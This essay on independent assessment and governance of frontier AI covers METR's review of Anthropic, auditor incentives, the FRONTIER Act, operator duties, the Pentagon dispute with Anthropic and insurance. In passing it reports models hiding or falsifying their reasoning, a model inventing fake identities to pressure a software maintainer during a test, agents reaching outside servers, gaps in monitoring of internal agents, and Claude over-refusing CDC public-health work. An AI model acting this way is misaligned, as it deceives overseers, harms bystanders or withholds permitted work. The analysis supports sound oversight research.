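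Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 is strictly less than 2, but "not yet" suggests a margin that the estimate didn't have, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic declared the threshold met, but it cited the models it expected to build, so METR may not have persuaded it. An outsider had read both versions, which is how the public learned that they differed.

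This is also better evidence of METR's independence than its main finding, that Anthropic was speeding up. Investors may well have welcomed that finding two weeks before Anthropic's share sale, but the company had nothing to gain from the news that its public report was more reassuring than its private one.

### An experiment with factory auditors

The best evidence on how pay and selection affect auditors comes from polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law there required certain factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

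Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
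4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. If all the reported violations were real, 56% of the plants that passed (52 of every 93) were over the limit, so a clean report gave the regulator almost no information about whether a plant complied.

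The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. If the same reduction applied to particulates, about 20% of the plants that passed would have been over the limit instead of 56%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful only under the new one. That suggests the rules mattered more than the honesty of particular auditors.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation in readings. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, presumably because they now had more reason to fear the regulator. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they couldn't separate the effect of random assignment from that of central payment or repeat measurements.

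The lesson about payment applies most directly to private audit firms, since METR charges no fee. But Anthropic chose METR, much as a Gujarat factory chose its auditor. A law could take that choice away from frontier developers by making them pay into a common fund and letting a public body assign the assessors. If Anthropic's revenue held at its third-quarter pace, a 0.1% levy on that company alone would raise $68 million a year, more than four times CAISI's budget.

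Random assignment would be harder to copy. Many firms in Gujarat could take the same measurements, but few organisations can examine a frontier model, and they specialise. A developer might be assigned a biology specialist when it needed an expert on deception.

Repeat measurements would work for simple claims about AI, such as how often a filter blocks dangerous requests. But nobody can measure a model's hidden tendencies as reliably as an engineer can remeasure the soot from a chimney. Gujarat also had a legal limit on pollution and a regulator that could punish plants for exceeding it. Without those, honest reports might not have made the air cleaner.

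### Five conditions for embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with access close to that of senior staff. By mid-September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had publicly supported the idea. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter on how to do it, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as well as people who run assessment organisations. The letter sets five conditions:

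1. Evaluators are independent. The developer doesn't own them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
2. The developer brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them disagree in public.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and evidence, and can speak directly to the board. Any redaction process has a time limit and protects only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
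4. The developer can't retaliate for unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the senior staff who do similar work.

No company has publicly shown that it meets all five conditions, though Anthropic meets some of them, at least on paper. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, which goes a long way towards meeting the second condition. METR's researchers can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, as the fifth requires.

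Accenture less clearly meets the first condition. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to sell services based on Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. METR has no comparable commercial business with Anthropic.

Сизов reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's publications. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified. These terms limit Anthropic more than those of the November assessment, which let it redact anything that wasn't already public. But one of the categories covers information about how Anthropic designs its models, so a future report could still lose important evidence. Anthropic could also retaliate by withdrawing METR's access, though not by cutting its income, which comes from donors.

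Other developers have given assessors short-term access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. This time METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. So an assessor can have deep access without losing most of its evidence to redaction, though these companies were not asked to reveal how fast their research was progressing.

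METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, also spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. Assessors can find such weaknesses in a short visit, but checking the fixes requires a later one.

### Limits that access does not remove

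Even an assessor with full access to a company's documents and systems would have to rely on immature methods. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. Financial auditors check standardised claims, but AI companies rarely make such claims about safety, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to do well on such tests. Cotra works at METR, so this criticism comes from within the profession.

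*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that assessors also find it harder to measure what the newest models can do. When models already solve nearly every task in a benchmark, a much better model can score only slightly higher. This was a growing problem with the benchmarks in METR's study of Anthropic.

More realistic tests might help, especially with models that recognise artificial tests, but they can put bystanders at risk. During a UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny. UK AISI said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

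Assessors may also be losing some of their best evidence. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and assessors read it for signs of deception. But according to Mills's sources, some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it.

Even AAL-1 assumes that assessors can read a model's reasoning. This access is less useful if the model leaves out important steps. Assessors may therefore need a say in how developers train their models, so that the reasoning continues to include those steps.

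## Should an outside assessor's finding be able to stop a release?

METR could publish its disagreement with Anthropic's August risk report, but it could not make the company correct the report or hold back a model. A law could give an assessor's finding more force, to varying degrees.

| Force of the finding | What the developer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Nothing | METR's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude |
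| Publication | Nothing, though customers and officials may react | METR's review of the August risk report |
| Comply or explain | Fix the problem or answer for not fixing it | Replies to assessors under the FRONTIER Act |
| Trigger for government | Obey if an official decides to act | The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour report |
| Veto | Hold the product back until it passes | Certificates for medical devices in Europe |

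Compulsory testing does not by itself give the results much force. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore let models through by being slow. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the deployment of models that failed their tests.

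### What the FRONTIER Act would do

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for public comment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). In July they turned one part of it into a bill, the FRONTIER Act (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Both the draft and the bill rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors that the government would license.

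The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to hire an IVO if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the IVOs. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of their methods.

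The bill's standard is a legal version of the break-even rule. A developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The bill doesn't specify how to measure these or whose benefits count, so each IVO would have to work that out in a plan the government approved. The standard also covers only catastrophes, using the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53, so a model that routinely misled its users could meet it.

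The developer would choose and pay its IVO. The bill doesn't ban making an IVO's payment depend on its results, and it leaves rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest to later regulations. It does ban such payment for a separate yearly audit of whether a developer has followed its own framework, even though the IVO's judgement matters more.

An IVO must report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold a bad report. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will make the recommended corrections, and the IVO has seven days to judge whether that is enough. A developer that refuses to answer or denies the IVO access can face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A month of the maximum penalty would be about 1% of what a month's delay might cost Anthropic. The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to make the corrections,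 though regulations might.

If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may then suspend the model, including its internal use and further development, but doesn't have to. The secretary can also act without an IVO's report. An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
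2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to decide the case. The secretary must show adequate evidence for the order, but also chooses the hearing officer.
3. The secretary can then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in court. Before that, it can bring only constitutional claims.

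The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of the harm. Under that wording, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster doesn't have to be close. A 1% chance of catastrophe at some unknown date might qualify, though a court could read the definition more strictly.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes these orders as the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on such grounds. If the bill had been law in June 2026, the government would have needed to explain why it was shutting down Fable or cite another kind of danger. But Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who signed the Fable letter, would still have made the decision.

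The larger gap, according to Sexton, is that neither text requires anyone to decide before a release whether to block the model. A developer could launch a new model the day after an IVO's report, and the next report might not be due for six months. The IVO has to keep monitoring in the meantime, and the government can order an extra assessment, but the launch doesn't have to wait for either.

None of this is law. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Even if they do, its deadlines mean that compulsory IVO assessments might not begin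 for about 18 months.

### Two weaker designs

Anthropic's draft bill, which would make the government go to court to block a model, also gives assessors a smaller role. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), they would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. They too would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger, but the 72 hours would start only when they completed their assessment. In a study as long as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, an assessor who found a danger in the second week could wait more than two months to report it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the IVO reaches its conclusion.

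In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that offering a weak text as a starting point was itself a bad sign.

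A California bill, SB 813, would have rewarded developers for passing an outside assessment rather than punishing them for failing. Introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, it would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems. Certification would have been voluntary, but an early version of the bill gave certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill stalled that year.

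SB 813 would have shielded the developer from lawsuits, while the FRONTIER Act shields the assessor. To win a lawsuit against a licensed IVO over a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act, a plaintiff would have to prove that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Victims could still sue the developer.

### What a veto would cost

Suppose developers want to release 1,000 models, 20 of which are unsafe, meaning they would cause serious harm. An assessor catches 90% of the unsafe models and wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones.

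| | Fail | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20 unsafe models | 18 | 2 |
| 980 safe models | 49 | 931 |

Nearly three-quarters of the models that fail (49 of 67) are safe. Whether a veto is still worthwhile depends on how the harm from releasing an unsafe model (H) compares with the benefit lost by blocking a safe one (B). The veto prevents 18H of harm and loses 49B of benefit, so it is worthwhile if H is more than about 2.7 times B (49 / 18). If only 2 of the 1,000 models were unsafe, H would have to be about 28 times B. A veto, like compulsory review, therefore suits only the few models that might do grave harm.

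In the earlier example H was 1,000 times B, so a veto would easily be worthwhile, but it would not be sufficient. Of the 933 models that pass, 2 are unsafe. That is about 0.21%, more than twice society's break-even point of 0.1%, so a pass from this assessor would not be enough to justify releasing a model with so much potential for harm.

The veto matters most when the assessor is moderately worried, or when the developer has persuaded itself not to believe a bad result. A model that fails the assessment has a 27% chance of being unsafe (18 / 67). The developer in the earlier example broke even at 9%, so if it believed the assessor, it would hold the model back even without a legal duty to do so. But if the assessor put the chance at 5%, the developer would release the model, even though the risk was 50 times too high for society.

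A right of appeal reduces the loss from wrongly failing safe models. Suppose developers appeal every failure, and each appeal takes a month. Appeals free 80% of the safe models that failed, but also 10% of the unsafe ones. About 10 safe models stay blocked, and the other 39 lose a month of benefit. If B builds up evenly over a year, the total loss falls from 49B to about 13B. The veto is then worthwhile even if H is slightly smaller than B.

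But the appeal also releases 1.8 more unsafe models on average. It gains about 36B and loses 1.8H, so it does more good than harm only if H is less than about 20 times B. This kind of appeal would suit ordinary faults. For possible catastrophes, the appeal body would have to be much more accurate, or only check whether the assessor had followed the rules. Appeals also correct only mistaken fails, because no developer will appeal against a pass.

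### When private ratings had legal force

Credit rating agencies are private companies that rate bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. From 1975, US regulators wrote recognised agencies' ratings into their rules, for example by letting brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. Many investors could buy only bonds with good ratings, so a poor rating worked almost like a veto for some sellers.

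Credit rating agencies originally charged investors for ratings, but later began charging the companies that issued the bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared two agencies that switched at different times, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. Between those dates, Moody's gave the same corporate bonds higher ratings on average than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

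Banks later packaged home loans into complicated securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

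Payment only partly explains this. The agencies' models also badly underestimated what would happen if house prices fell across the whole country, because there was little recent data on such a fall. An agency with no conflict of interest might have made some of the same mistakes, and AI assessors have even less experience of the disasters they are trying to predict.

The history of credit ratings also shows that competition can make assessors more lenient when the company under assessment chooses among them. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained customers, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. This counts against one of the main hopes for IVOs, which is that competing assessors will improve their methods. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, praises the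 FRONTIER Act for licensing such assessors. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. Both are right that test methods will need to change quickly.

In 2010 Congress told regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules and exposed rating agencies to more liability when sellers quoted their ratings in official offering documents. The agencies refused permission to quote them, sales of some new bonds stopped, and regulators quickly waived the requirement to include the ratings. This is a good argument for giving IVOs some protection, since a small firm might refuse to assess frontier models if one error could bankrupt it. But the FRONTIER Act's near-total immunity goes further than this argument requires. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability for carelessness.

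### Who would answer for a veto?

The strongest case for binding findings is that developers sometimes ignore warnings. OpenAI's executives dismissed their own employees' concerns about monitoring, and they might also have dismissed an outside assessor without legal power. The honest auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, had the backing of a regulator with the power to punish.

Opponents can reply that a veto would give an unelected private firm power over products that millions of people use. US courts also distrust this kind of power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set binding terms for others. In 2025 it upheld a telephone subsidy programme that relied on a private administrator, because the government agency kept the final say. If Congress gave IVOs a veto, the law would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge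 if an official could review their decisions.

Developers are also unelected, and they decide on releases now. But as Sexton warns, letting the commerce secretary make the final decision would delay enforcement and expose it to politics.

Capture is a serious risk because IVOs have so few potential clients. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. An IVO that worked equally for all five would lose a fifth of its income if one left, and an IVO with a single client would lose all of it. Khan suggests that a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent at that scale.

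The FRONTIER Act creates the opposite incentive by putting an IVO's licence at risk if the IVO approves inadequate precautions. An IVO can keep its licence by showing that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That might encourage honesty, but it might also encourage IVOs to write long lists of minor warnings that protect them and give the government little information.

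A developer could weaken a veto further by shopping for a lenient assessor. If it could secretly try three, each with an independent 10% chance of missing the danger, an unsafe model would have a 27% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.9³). Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would see each report, but the bill doesn't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient IVO next time. A public body that assigned the assessors would solve this more directly.

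A veto could also make developers less candid. Like Boeing's staff with MCAS, AI developers would have a reason to play down a worrying test result. Penalties for hiding evidence can help, but only if they are large compared with the value of a release.

A temporary hold would keep much of the protection of a veto without giving a private firm the final decision. Every model above a certain capability level would need an assessment before release, and a failed assessment would stop the release for 30 days while an official decided whether to confirm the finding. In the example, the hold itself would delay the 49 safe models by a month each, a total loss of about 4B, compared with 49B under a permanent veto.

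The law would also have to settle what happens if the official misses the deadline. Under OpenAI's proposal for CAISI, a missed deadline lets the developer go ahead. That is a poor default for a model that has already failed an assessment and, in this example, has a 27% chance of being unsafe.

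## What can the organisations that run AI systems decide?

After a model passes an assessment and goes on sale, a hospital, bank, school or army still has to decide whether it is reliable enough for a particular task. These operators can refuse to use the model, but they have much less power when the developer refuses to let them use it.

### What operators know and what they can't see

An operator knows where it will use a model, what harm a mistake would cause there and who might catch it. Suppose a model misreads 2 scans in every 100. If a doctor checks each result and catches 90% of the mistakes, 2 in every 1,000 scans lead to an error that reaches a patient. If the doctor is rushed, or has come to trust the model, and catches only half, the figure rises to 10 in every 1,000, even though the developer's test results would be the same.

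A model can also work less well in a new place. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program from the software company Epic that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the program on about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The program missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was right. Epic had reported considerably better accuracy. The program was far simpler than a frontier model, but a developer's figures can mislead a hospital in the same way today.

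Safeguards that a developer designs for the general public are sometimes too strict for an operator whose staff are experts. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's public health requests, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

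Operators know much less about how the developer trained the model, what went wrong in its internal tests and how close the decision to release was. They can run their own trials, but a small trial reveals little about rare failures. If a model makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 300 tasks has a 97% chance of showing none. The developer may also change a model that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, which would make the operator's trial out of date.

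### What EU law will require of operators

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers, but Articles 26 and 27 also place duties on operators of "high-risk" systems. High-risk systems include AI for certain listed purposes, such as scoring people's credit, and AI used as a safety component of some regulated products.

Under Article 26, an operator must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the operator has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities.

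Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some operators to assess how a system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm, who will oversee it and how people can complain. They send the results to a regulator but don't have to wait for approval, and the Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

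Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

| Use | When do the duties start? | Rights assessment first? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking emergency patients by urgency | 2 December 2027 | Yes, if the hospital is public or provides a public service |
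| AI in a medical device that needs outside certification | 2 August 2028 | No |
| Scoring a person's credit | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Grading students or deciding admissions | 2 December 2027 | Yes, if the school is public or provides a public service |
| Helping with homework | Usually never | No |
| Purely military use | Never, because the Act exempts it | No |

Operators also take on more responsibility if they use a model outside its intended purpose. Under Article 25, a school that uses a general chatbot to grade exams can become the legal provider of a high-risk system, with much heavier duties.

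The duty to suspend an AI system is only as effective as the operator's monitoring. A nurse who oversees a system may notice a fault but have no authority to switch the system off, much like the Boeing employees who recognised the danger of MCAS. The requirement to give overseers authority is therefore at least as important as the requirement to train them.

### The Department of War and Claude

The US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, wanted to use Claude in ways that Anthropic did not allow. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military already permitted offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

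In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also said that giving up these limits would contradict its purpose.

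Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which implied that Claude was a danger to national security. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which implied that Claude was essential, to compel the company to supply it without the restrictions.

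Amodei refused on 26 February, and the government responded with three measures:

1. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some agencies to phase it out.
2. Hegseth barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence.
3. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes this as the first such designation of an American company.

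The day after the formal designation, Emil Michael, the official who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each law has its own route for a challenge.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
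|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law, Section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who may manipulate a product and so deny its function |
| Why did the government act? | To retaliate for Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
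| Result | Struck down this designation and both wider bans | Upheld this designation, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the department had little evidence of any danger. Once the military has Claude, Anthropic can't see the military's requests, change the model or shut it down. The two restrictions existed only in writing. The department and its cloud suppliers also test each new version themselves. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

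The appeals court in Washington considered future versions of Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), it reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law to cover deliberate, deceptive sabotage, not an honest supplier enforcing its contract. CCIA, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could give the government a way to coerce contractors.

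The majority was right that an operator depends on its developer for the next version. But the department would depend on any replacement developer in the same way, and it can reject a new version that fails its tests. The department has a better argument about wartime contracts. Michael said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called the company for permission in real time, which could be unworkable during an attack.

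Both cases could continue for years. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that 17 former national security officials supported the request a week later. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios (2026) expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling.

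### May a developer refuse a government?

Neither court ordered Anthropic to supply Claude for the two forbidden uses. Lin also accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. A developer can therefore still refuse, but the courts disagreed about what the government may do to it afterwards.

The surviving designation is much narrower than what Hegseth first announced. It keeps Claude out of the department's own information systems, including those its contractors work on, but Lin's ruling lifted the bans on other agencies and on contractors' unrelated business. Refusal can still be very expensive. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Henderson pointed out that any company replacing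 Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the designation. The government never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so neither court had to decide whether the Act could take even that choice away.

I think Anthropic has a stronger case for a say over weapons than over surveillance. Whether Claude is reliable enough to select targets is partly a technical question, and Anthropic has seen the model fail in ways that the department may not have. The department knows more about the weapon and the people supervising it, so neither can judge the whole system alone. A model used for surveillance could work perfectly and still do harm. Congress should decide how much surveillance to allow, and a software company has no special competence on that question. But Congress has not updated the law, and the Americans under surveillance would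 have no part in the contract negotiations.

A developer's refusal also covers only its own model. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the department's AI portal on 31 August (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An operator with several suppliers can choose the most permissive one, so a limit that binds every supplier would have to come from law.

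### Schools that set a stricter bar

In September 2026, the two largest US school districts rejected tools that were freely on sale. New York City banned student use of generative AI for one year from preschool to eighth grade. The ban covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the total, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). Up to 50,000 high school students may join trials of five approved tools, with tight limits such as 15 minutes a week on Quill, a reading and writing tool. Los Angeles went further and blocked generative AI on school devices for all students, LAist reported.

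These schools judged success differently from the developers. A chatbot that writes a student's essay has done what the student asked, but the school wanted the student to learn to write. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* warns that generative AI can be inaccurate or biased and can help students avoid the thinking they need to do themselves. A more accurate model would fix only some of these problems and might make the last one worse.

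Neither district had conclusive evidence. Some studies have found that AI tutors improve learning, while others have linked AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). New York's regular software review checks only privacy and security, so the city can't yet tell which products help students learn. It plans to expand the review, and a group that includes students, parents, teachers and experts will make recommendations in April 2027.

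A temporary ban is a reasonable response to this uncertainty, because schools have teachers to fall back on and can reverse the decision. A ban is harder to justify for students who have no good alternative. New York exempts assistive technology for students with disabilities and necessary tools for those learning English.

The bans may be hard to enforce. Klein (2026) points out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that companies are building generative AI into many of the digital tools schools use. Los Angeles has blocked generative AI on school devices, but students can still open a chatbot on their own phones. Both districts had banned ChatGPT soon after its launch, then softened their positions in 2023, according to Tech Policy Press (2026).

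### What insurers will and won't cover

Operators may have to pay when a model fails. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its website's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline had suggested it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. The damages were about C$650, but other operators could face much larger claims. Developers' standard terms often limit how much of the loss an operator can recover from them.

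Insurance can turn this risk into a yearly price. If a failure would cost an operator $1 million and has a 2% chance of happening in a year, an insurer has to charge more than $20,000. If better testing halves the chance, the premium can fall by about $10,000, so the operator saves money if the testing costs less than that.

Some insurers would rather not cover AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional clauses that remove generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader clause that excludes almost any use of AI from policies covering directors and professional mistakes. An operator whose policy has such a clause must pay for AI failures itself, buy special cover or stop using the AI.

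Insurers worry especially about many customers relying on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will almost never pay more than about $20 million. If all the operators use one model and fail together, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. The average loss is the same, but a $1 billion loss could bankrupt the insurer.

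Specialist insurers are trying to cover these risks by testing systems first. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI tool performs much worse than it did initially. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and links certification to insurance.

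These schemes have one advantage over the credit rating agencies, because an insurer that approves a bad system has to pay claims. But it pays only up to the policy's limit, and only for harm that someone can prove and sue over. A student who learns less because of a chatbot will probably never make a claim. Insurers also have little influence over the military, since the US government usually bears its own losses instead of buying insurance, and US law largely shields it from lawsuits over combat.

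## May a developer impose risk on people who have not agreed to it?

An operator can turn down a model and an insurer can refuse to cover it, but a bystander has no such choice. People who use ChatGPT have at least accepted its terms of service. Nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part in the test that led OpenAI's agents to its servers, and nobody in Australia had agreed to the intrusion into the Medicare portal.

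*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) sorts the people affected by a risk into three roles, which can overlap: those exposed to it, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. A developer decides and benefits, while a user benefits and is exposed. The risk to a bystander, who may be exposed without benefiting or deciding, is the hardest to justify.

### What users agree to

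Consent normally counts only if people understand the main risks, have a real alternative and can withdraw. Terms of service fall furthest short on understanding. The researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. The students spent 51 seconds on average on terms that should have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 98% missed a clause that demanded their first-born child as payment.

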